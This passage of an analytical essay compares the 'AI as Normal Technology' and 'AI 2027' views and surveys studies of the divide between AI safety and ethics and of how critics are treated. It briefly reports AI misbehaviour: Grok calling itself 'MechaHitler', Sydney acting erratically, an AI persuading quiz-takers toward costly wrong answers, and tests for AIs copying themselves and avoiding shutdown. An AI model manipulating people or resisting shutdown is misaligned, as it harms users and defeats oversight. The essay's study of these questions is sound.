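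They weaken this advantage when they restate their thesis. They write that its core is a causal framework for how AI affects society, not any specific effect, and they accept that many readers will find it almost tautological. A tautology can't guide policy, because it is true whatever happens. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum adds, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, that the broad automation of work Narayanan expects would itself be highly abnormal. The useful part of the view is the claim that obstacles to diffusion will remain strong even against much more capable AI, which, unlike a tautology, could be false.

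Their advice to ignore breakthroughs also conflicts with a footnote in the *Guide*, where they say they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that within ten years, and that the normal-technology view has a 50 percent chance of being wrong if it happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the view is wrong is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10, or 14 percent. If a breakthrough in automated research raises the chance of recursive self-improvement to 30 percent, the overall chance rises to 22 percent. So some breakthroughs should make people more skeptical of the view. Narayanan (2026) seems to allow for this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives.

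### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November five of them and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, published a list of what they agreed on in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The list uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

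1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems.
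7. AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
8. Transparency, independent audits and reporting are worthwhile.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Each side concedes less in the first two points than it seems to, because strong AGI is defined as a machine that can do everything the best people can. Such a machine would of course be unlike electricity. The groups still disagree about whether anyone will build one soon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least fifty years.

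The sixth point matters more for pluralism because it supports a rival's research program. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that investing in research on aligning both current and future systems is important, even though they expect other safeguards to provide most of the protection. The statement's examples, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying its internal mechanisms, are all fairly close to existing models. They don't include agent foundations, so the agreement doesn't clearly extend to the most speculative work.

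People can recommend the same policy for different reasons. *AI 2027* calls for audits because a superintelligence might escape, while Narayanan and Kapoor want them because companies cut corners. A government can require audits without deciding which view is right.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Asterisk statement that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. In the *Guide* they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also plan to measure when AI agents reach the abilities needed to transform particular industries. If those industries changed immediately after agents reached that level, it would count against their claim about diffusion.

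When *AI 2027* was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, because of later events and improvements to their model. Forecasters should update like this, but these updates don't show what would make them give up the theory. They also agreed that it wouldn't surprise them much if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. So a run of embarrassing AI failures would count very little against their theory, just as impressive new models would count very little against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

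The two remaining tests are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit in both areas. The AI Futures Project replied that people had thought so before, until Philip Tetlock found "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events unusually well, and others found ways to combine their forecasts.

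Language models are close to matching the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, runs a contest called ForecastBench that scores each forecast by the square of its error. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, and the institute projected that the models would catch up around November 2026. Matching the superforecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is that AI will not meaningfully outperform human teams with tools. They have since said that better AI will improve human forecasts as well. If the human team may use the best AI available, AI alone could hardly ever beat it by much, so they need to specify which tools the team may use.

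In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a human or an AI tried to talk them into particular answers. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, who were paid for succeeding, including when it argued for wrong answers that reduced the quiz takers' earnings. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the losses were small, the humans weren't trained persuaders, and fooling someone about a quiz answer is easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them. The prediction about serious self-harm is still open and would be hard to test ethically.

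### The evidence so far

AI adoption looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the *Guide*, they report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". In their May 2026 sequel, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Thompson's evidence that unemployment was below 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects most of their view but concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market.

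Some evidence supports the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2025 that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost a substantial number of jobs.

The two sides also disagree about how to read adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the fraction of doctors who use AI includes those who only have it transcribe dictated notes. In one survey, 11 percent of doctors asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 percent did in 2024.

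Even an ordinary labor market does little to settle the dispute with *AI 2027*, which also predicts gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives. The employment figures are better evidence against people who expected language models to cause mass unemployment by now.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In July 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In the Asterisk statement that November, both sides still expected that AI in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently, so such a discovery before then would count against both.

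Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they would expect quick progress in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof and a failed attempt hurts nobody. Progress on self-driving cars is slower because their mistakes can kill people. This is a good reply, and winning an Olympiad medal doesn't change how factories operate. But they also wrote that AI would "blow past" people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. That claim will be much less reassuring if the exceptions grow to include most of mathematics and programming.

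Automated AI research is the most important evidence, because both sides say that recursive self-improvement would count against the normal-technology view. According to the Asterisk statement, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI's abilities in this area were advancing very rapidly. But *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists an August 2026 essay based on two case studies, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Both can be true, since an AI can improve quickly at well-defined projects and still be poor at deciding what to study. But if this progress brings recursive self-improvement closer, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account it should make them somewhat less confident in the normal-technology view.

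The record on misbehavior is mixed too. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, running on one of the world's biggest social networks, called itself "MechaHitler". Its owners took it down only briefly, and the AI Futures Project observes that millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected bad behavior to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. They were right that someone would intervene, but nobody had caught the problem in an earlier, harmless test.

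Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a similar example. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. The *Guide* adds that some harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users, such as "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that nobody had put Sydney in charge of anything important, but a trial in a harmless setting catches only the failures that its designers think to look for. That is a reason to want external controls, as they do, and also to doubt that early trials will screen out every badly behaved system.

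### An experiment in disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run one on AI risk in the spring of 2023, published the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study recruited 22 people for about eight weeks, half of them specialists worried about AI and half skeptics, mostly superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the danger from AI by 2100.

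At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent, and both had changed little. One of the best questions the researchers found for narrowing the gap was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. They concluded that the groups disagreed mainly because of broader beliefs about how the world works, such as how quickly it usually changes and who carries the burden of proof, and much less because one side had missed an argument.

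The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Many of the skeptics, then, were not confident that AI would turn out well. They mostly doubted that disaster would come so soon. The study had 22 participants, whom the researchers picked for their disagreement, so it doesn't show how common either opinion is, but it does suggest that more conversation alone won't bring the sides together.

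In 2025 the institute checked the short-term predictions from an earlier, larger tournament held in 2022. Both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the Olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. This is a reason to put less trust in the skeptics' judgment about how fast AI can plausibly advance. But the institute found little relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their worry about extinction, so the results don't show that the worried people understood the long run better.

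### Which side is dominant

Each side describes itself as the neglected one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the superintelligence view had become so dominant in discussion of AI that people immersed in it might not know a coherent alternative existed. The AI Futures Project answered with its count of research papers and added that legislatures had passed no laws against catastrophic misalignment. The claim about laws was soon out of date. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring developers of the largest models to publish how they would handle catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

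Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project could both be right about which view of AI is dominant, because they are mostly counting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor look at what people talk about, while the AI Futures Project looks at where researchers work and what laws cover. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that their own view is widely shared but rarely put into words. That would make their view dominant among hospital managers and the other view dominant in arguments about the future, which is plausible.

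In 2026 neither side could easily claim to be ignored. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion that September, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. The same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "extremely influential". Prospect had earlier called it important but much less hyped than the warnings of people like Kokotajlo. The critic who conceded the labor-market point suspects, in the LessWrong version of the critique, *AI is not normal technology*, that the essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true.

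Claims of neglect matter because people use them to ask for special protection. An alignment researcher can fairly cite the small number of alignment papers when asking for a research grant, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite how few headlines their view gets when asking an editor for space. But neglect in research doesn't entitle anyone to more press attention, or vice versa.

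## Studies of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* forecasters about the future, but the two groups have debated in person and published a joint list of what they agree on. Relations between AI safety and AI ethics are worse. AI safety includes alignment research as well as work on making current models reliable and hard to misuse. People on each side have argued that the other's work doesn't deserve equal standing, either because it is bad research or because it addresses the wrong problem. In the last few years, some researchers have tried to measure the divide.

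### Whether work on superintelligence is science

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres once belonged to the movement they both now criticize. In a 2024 paper, they argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. An engineer testing a program that reads X-rays knows what images it will receive and what counts as a mistake. But a machine that is supposed to do anything has no normal conditions of use, so testers can learn little from any set of tests about how it will behave elsewhere. Gebru and Torres also criticize researchers for promising "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it.

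Many people in agent foundations would agree with much of Gebru and Torres's argument. They turned to theory because they had doubts about testing, and MIRI doesn't want anyone to build superhuman AI either. So the argument is stronger against companies that promise safe AGI than against theorists. The theorists can also reply that they are trying to supply the precise definitions Gebru and Torres find missing. So far, though, they have produced little that an engineer could use in a test.

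The rest of the argument is historical. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits, and that the other ideologies grew up around it. In the same discussion, Gebru calls the result "basically a secular religion". According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups.

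An idea's ancestry is weak evidence against it. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a eugenicist, and people who audit hiring software for racial bias use methods he developed. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. A more relevant claim is that the old attitudes persist and affect whose injuries count. But this is hard to test, because it requires showing that a company would have built a less harmful chatbot if its founders had held different beliefs. An ethicist who relies on that claim can't fairly dismiss agent foundations just for being hard to test.

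Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender call many AI publications "junk science" in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say that nobody can reproduce the work, companies keep the details secret, and the tests don't measure what they are supposed to. Their main examples are Microsoft's paper claiming to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and OpenAI's own reports on that model. OpenAI said GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, but the company wouldn't disclose the data, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

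This is a good standard, and the theorems on logical induction meet it because anyone can read the proofs. Hanna and Bender don't object to theory in general, since they count theory building about present harms as solid research. Their criticism applies to company reports and to people who worry about extinction because of those reports. They were themselves much too confident in denying that language models can reason, a position that became hard to defend once models reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard.

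### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague, and the four researchers objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

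Gebru told Truthdig that a decade earlier the people who worried about superintelligence were a fringe group she could avoid. She began writing about them once they had gained influence over funding and the biggest AI companies. Her complaint is therefore mostly about their support and influence, not about whether their work should be tolerated. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

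Opposing a rival's funding doesn't breach symmetry, but calling the rival's work a "distraction" also makes the factual claim that attention to one problem reduces attention to the other.

### What safety researchers say about ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an objection they call the scoping argument, which is that ethics researchers ask for justice or inclusion without making clear what an engineer should change in the program. For instance, an engineer told to make a lending program fair has to know whether to equalize different groups' approval rates or their error rates, and achieving one may rule out the other. Roytburg and Miller take the objection from critics of AI ethics and from a review of responsible-AI practice, not from named safety researchers, so it is unclear how many people in safety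 hold it.

Anyone who defends agent foundations should be reluctant to dismiss vague calls for justice as impractical, because the same objection would disqualify many theorems. "Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as impractical, and its defenders ask for patience while others find a use for it. Fairness research is often much easier to apply, since a company that learns its program misjudges darker-skinned women can collect more photographs of them and measure again.

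The more common objection is that ethics researchers neglect the largest risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints each side makes about the other. Safety researchers say that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also say that their opponents answer them with pejoratives such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, as some of the writing above does. Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is a caricature, because both sides distrust AI companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same policies, and many people agree with parts of each.

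The philosopher Huw Price makes the most careful version of the objection about neglect in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to a *Nature* editorial against discussing an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone. People who dismiss the danger therefore have to be extremely sure, while those who raise it only have to show that it isn't negligible.

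The same rule applies to all risks, though it looks like a double standard. It would also protect an ethicist who warned of permanent tyranny. Price acknowledges that the rule seems to protect absurd prophecies of doom too. He answers that leading AI scientists consider the probability of an AI catastrophe far from tiny. That will not satisfy critics who think those scientists are too similar in background to judge, but the critics can't reasonably claim to be certain enough to ignore the risk altogether.

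Price's principle is about which risks to take seriously, and it doesn't imply that anyone should stop working on smaller ones. He recommends a research community that includes people concerned with either kind of harm.

### Pluralism from the ethics side

Researchers concerned with AI's social effects also appeal to pluralism. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has organized itself around a goal with no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so two people who both say they are working toward AGI may have different goals.

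The sixteen authors, who include Mitchell, want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to divide computing power among them more evenly. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they cite the long neglect of neural networks, and they worry that the field is now making the same mistake with other ideas. Their argument closely resembles the pluralist defense of agent foundations, and it is also a form of problem-level pluralism because it extends to the goals themselves.

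The paper doesn't say whether this variety should include work on existential risk. It comes closest when it warns that interested parties project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to support their demands for power and resources. That warning treats forecasts of disaster as hype and doesn't address researchers who make such forecasts and want less AI. The paper's own conditions would still admit quite a lot of alignment research. "Make AGI safe" is too vague to qualify, but finding out whether a machine can be designed so that it never resists being switched off is a specific goal that could plainly benefit people.

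In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a field may need strong consensus on one goal in some circumstances, such as the climate crisis. Shimi made the same kind of exception for alignment. The evidence for the climate exception is much stronger, but many alignment researchers believe they face an emergency too, and a general commitment to pluralism can't settle whether they are right.

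### Who writes papers with whom

Arguments like these come from a few outspoken people, whereas Roytburg and Miller looked for the divide in the behavior of thousands of researchers. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of them.

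In a trial on 225 papers, the safety terms matched 91 percent of the safety papers and the ethics terms matched 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the terms also matched about half of the irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term, for example, scores 0.75. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each person's papers, and then studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two. Of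 these, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorships join two people in the same camp, which is hard to reconcile with a network in which half the people are mixed. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within their camps. These figures imply about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the two. Links within a camp would then make up 4.92 of every 5.92, or 83.1 percent, which matches the main result without counting any links to a third group. So Roytburg and Miller must have either ignored the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. The second seems more likely, because under their strict definition a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could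 never have written a paper together.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Suppose two people write two papers together, both on fairness, and nothing else. The method classifies both people as ethics researchers because of those papers, then counts their collaboration as a link within ethics. A study could avoid this by classifying each person only by the papers they wrote without the collaborator in question.

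### Comparing the network with chance

Roytburg and Miller used two null models to test whether their results could be due to chance. Null models are artificial networks that keep some features of the real one and randomize the rest. The label shuffle keeps every co-authorship but assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The rewiring test keeps each person's label and number of co-authors but changes who the co-authors are. Roytburg and Miller ran each test a thousand times. If the randomized networks rarely produce a result as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

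The 83.1 percent figure was far above what either null model produced. But both models break the connection between a person's papers and their label, so neither corrects for the separation that the sorting method creates.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1 percent of those chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors (roughly 230 people). They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and 77.0 percent when they rewired the network. A few prolific people connect nearly everyone in this network, so the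 concentration has very little to do with safety and ethics.

The results on distance also complicate the picture of two camps. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, below the 21.5 percent found when the labels are random. But such a chain connects 23.6 percent of pairs within safety and only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics. Two ethics researchers are thus less likely to be connected this way than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, so ethics looks more like a scattered collection of small groups than a closed camp.

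The study also provides little evidence about speculative alignment research. The safety terms include "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "human feedback", and a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing harmful text counts as safety. Much of the work in agent foundations appears on forums, which the study leaves out. Most of the safety researchers in this network study existing models.

### Separation and hostility

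Roytburg and Miller suggest that quarrels over distraction and scoping underlie the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, but they don't test this. The difference in subject matter might be enough to explain the separation.

Comparing safety and ethics with other pairs of fields would help show whether it is unusual for 83 percent of co-authorships to stay within one field. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation, for example, have no well-known dispute. If their figure were also 83 percent, the one for safety and ethics would be ordinary, but if theirs were only 60 percent, the greater separation between safety and ethics would need explaining. The comparison fields would have to be similar in size to safety and ethics and share about as many topics and conferences, because differences in these could also affect the figure. Researchers could also check whether collaboration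 between safety and ethics fell after the public arguments of 2023.

Even then, co-authorship couldn't show which side was responsible, because a missing collaboration looks the same whichever side avoided it. Citations have a direction, so they could show whether safety researchers ignore ethics papers more than ethics researchers ignore safety papers. Evidence of a double standard would have to come from how researchers judge papers. For instance, an editor could send reviewers from both fields safety and ethics papers of similar quality and see whether they demand more evidence from papers in the other field than from papers in their own.

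### Headlines about extinction

The distraction charge is easier to test, at least in part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

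Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right about public opinion, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

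Headlines about extinction mostly did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The main exception was in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the fall just missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, and the result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to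 do so.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people much less worried about discrimination or job losses. But a person can rate two risks equally high, while money, press coverage and regulators' time devoted to one risk aren't available for the other. The ethicists' complaint was largely about those resources, which the experiments didn't measure. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, and to sign a petition, but the article's main text doesn't report those results. It also doesn't report whether headlines about immediate harms made people take extinction less seriously, which might worry a safety researcher.

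Finding out whether AI safety took funding from AI ethics would require another kind of study. AI ethics lost nothing if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its $336 million on malaria nets, but it lost a great deal if the money would have paid for audits of welfare software. Researchers would have to compare funders' decisions before and after they became interested in superintelligence, and ask the funders what they had turned down.

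Hoes was cautious about the findings in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true". People who ask others not to dismiss alignment research on limited evidence should be more careful with a result that supports their view.

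Campaigners focused on extinction may have a practical reason to discuss present harms too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure.

### A wider definition of safety

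Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, try to reduce the conflict by broadening what counts as AI safety. They worry that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives will feel excluded, and those who doubt the extinction forecasts will resist safety measures in general.

In November 2023 the researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, and another 117 by following references from eleven influential papers. They read these for relevance, kept 383, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as errors in training data or corrupted images that a program misreads. The smallest, on undesirable behavior, included papers on agents that modify themselves, machines that accept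 correction, and existential risk. Roughly a tenth of the 383 papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

These numbers depend heavily on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. "Robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data, so searching for it was bound to turn up many such papers. They acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the theoretical work on advanced AI appears. Their review shows that a great many engineers work on safety without thinking about extinction, but it can't show how much of the field is about extinction or which research gets funded.

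The review treats existential risk fairly, describing it as a significant area of research that still needs investigation. Its inclusion rules are less favorable to AI ethics than its title suggests. They exclude papers whose contributions apply only to one narrow use of AI, so a detailed study of a single welfare office's software would probably not qualify, however much it revealed about harm.

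Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and nuclear plants more reliable. Their approach includes alignment researchers in the field, but it is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the thinking behind agent foundations.

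## How forums, funders and institutions treat critics and outsiders

A field can define itself broadly and still treat its critics harshly. The best-known complaint of this kind comes from two critics within existential risk research, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. In 2021 Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the field's main academic centers.

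### A critique by two insiders

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that an unusual set of values, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the study of existential risk. The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best future is the one with the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (which often puts the far future ahead of people alive now).

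These values affect how researchers define their subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition makes a catastrophe of both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology. They suspect that few people would group the two together. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians.

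Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true. They worry that researchers who build contested values into an apparently neutral analysis will recommend dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance, to protect everyone. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, use more varied methods, and let the public deliberate about policy.

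In *Democratising Risk—or how EA [effective altruism] deals with critics*, a forum post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that the authors had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to disagree, and the published text was version 28. According to Cremer, some reviewers engaged generously, but others tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders. Senior scholars said privately that people could lose grants from sources like Open Philanthropy if they criticized central figures. Cremer added that "we don't know if these concerns are warranted".

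Cremer says reviewers set an extremely high burden of proof for the argument for democracy, even though it had a lot of research behind it. Yet the field had adopted "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, with almost no peer-reviewed support. If that is accurate, the reviewers held the argument for democracy to a stricter standard than the field applied to its own ideas. Checking this would require comparing their comments on this paper with their comments on more orthodox ones, but neither set is public.

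### The replies

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, apologized for what the authors had gone through and offered to fund critical work. A grantmaker named Nick wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

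These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want to be seen punishing critics. Their later grants would better show whether they actually punished any. But people may censor themselves even if the threat is imaginary. One commenter stayed anonymous because open disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant in the movement, and Cremer reported that many people had privately expressed thanks for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write.

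A commenter called Rubi offered another explanation for the hostile reviews, that the paper was poorly argued. For example, the paper says it is unclear why slowing some technologies and speeding up others would work better than banning the dangerous ones. Rubi objected that the field has well-known answers to this, which the paper should at least have mentioned. Cremer replied that nobody expects other papers in the field to answer every objection, and that following the advice to concentrate on one topic would have prevented any critique of the approach as a whole.

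I would side with Rubi on the example and with Cremer on the breadth. 

Anyone who calls a position unclear should give the best known reason for that position. But a critique of a worldview has to cover many topics, and Narayanan and Kapoor asked for the same latitude when they declined to answer objections one by one.

Émile Torres, whom the forum had banned and several members had accused of harassment, later revealed having co-written an early draft of the paper. Some readers thought this might explain the hostility and that Cremer should have mentioned it. Cremer answered that the people who discouraged publication had seen only later drafts and did not know Torres had been involved. The authors had stopped working with Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and partly because they feared readers would dismiss anything with Torres's name on it. Cremer also wrote that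 people in the movement had been kind since publication.

Nearly all of this rests on Cremer's word. The reviewers who supposedly tried to block the paper remain anonymous and have not given their side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who according to Cremer called the paper polemical, wrote only to deny that he was Rubi and to say that he was on leave. The paper was published and the forum discussed it at length, so its authors were tolerated, but the public record doesn't show whether they lost any support.

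The commenters also argued about whether a funder may consider an applicant's conclusions. One thought it obvious that an animal rights foundation can prefer people who care about animals. Another doubted that people who all share an assumption would be as good at finding the truth, and said funders find it hard to tell bad work from work they disagree with.

Having more funders, as Cremer proposed, would help unorthodox projects get funded. Suppose a funder turns down a good but unorthodox project 60 percent of the time. If five funders decide independently, the chance that all of them turn it down is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. But if the five share friends, advisers and assumptions, the chance stays much closer to 60 percent.

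### Prizes for criticism

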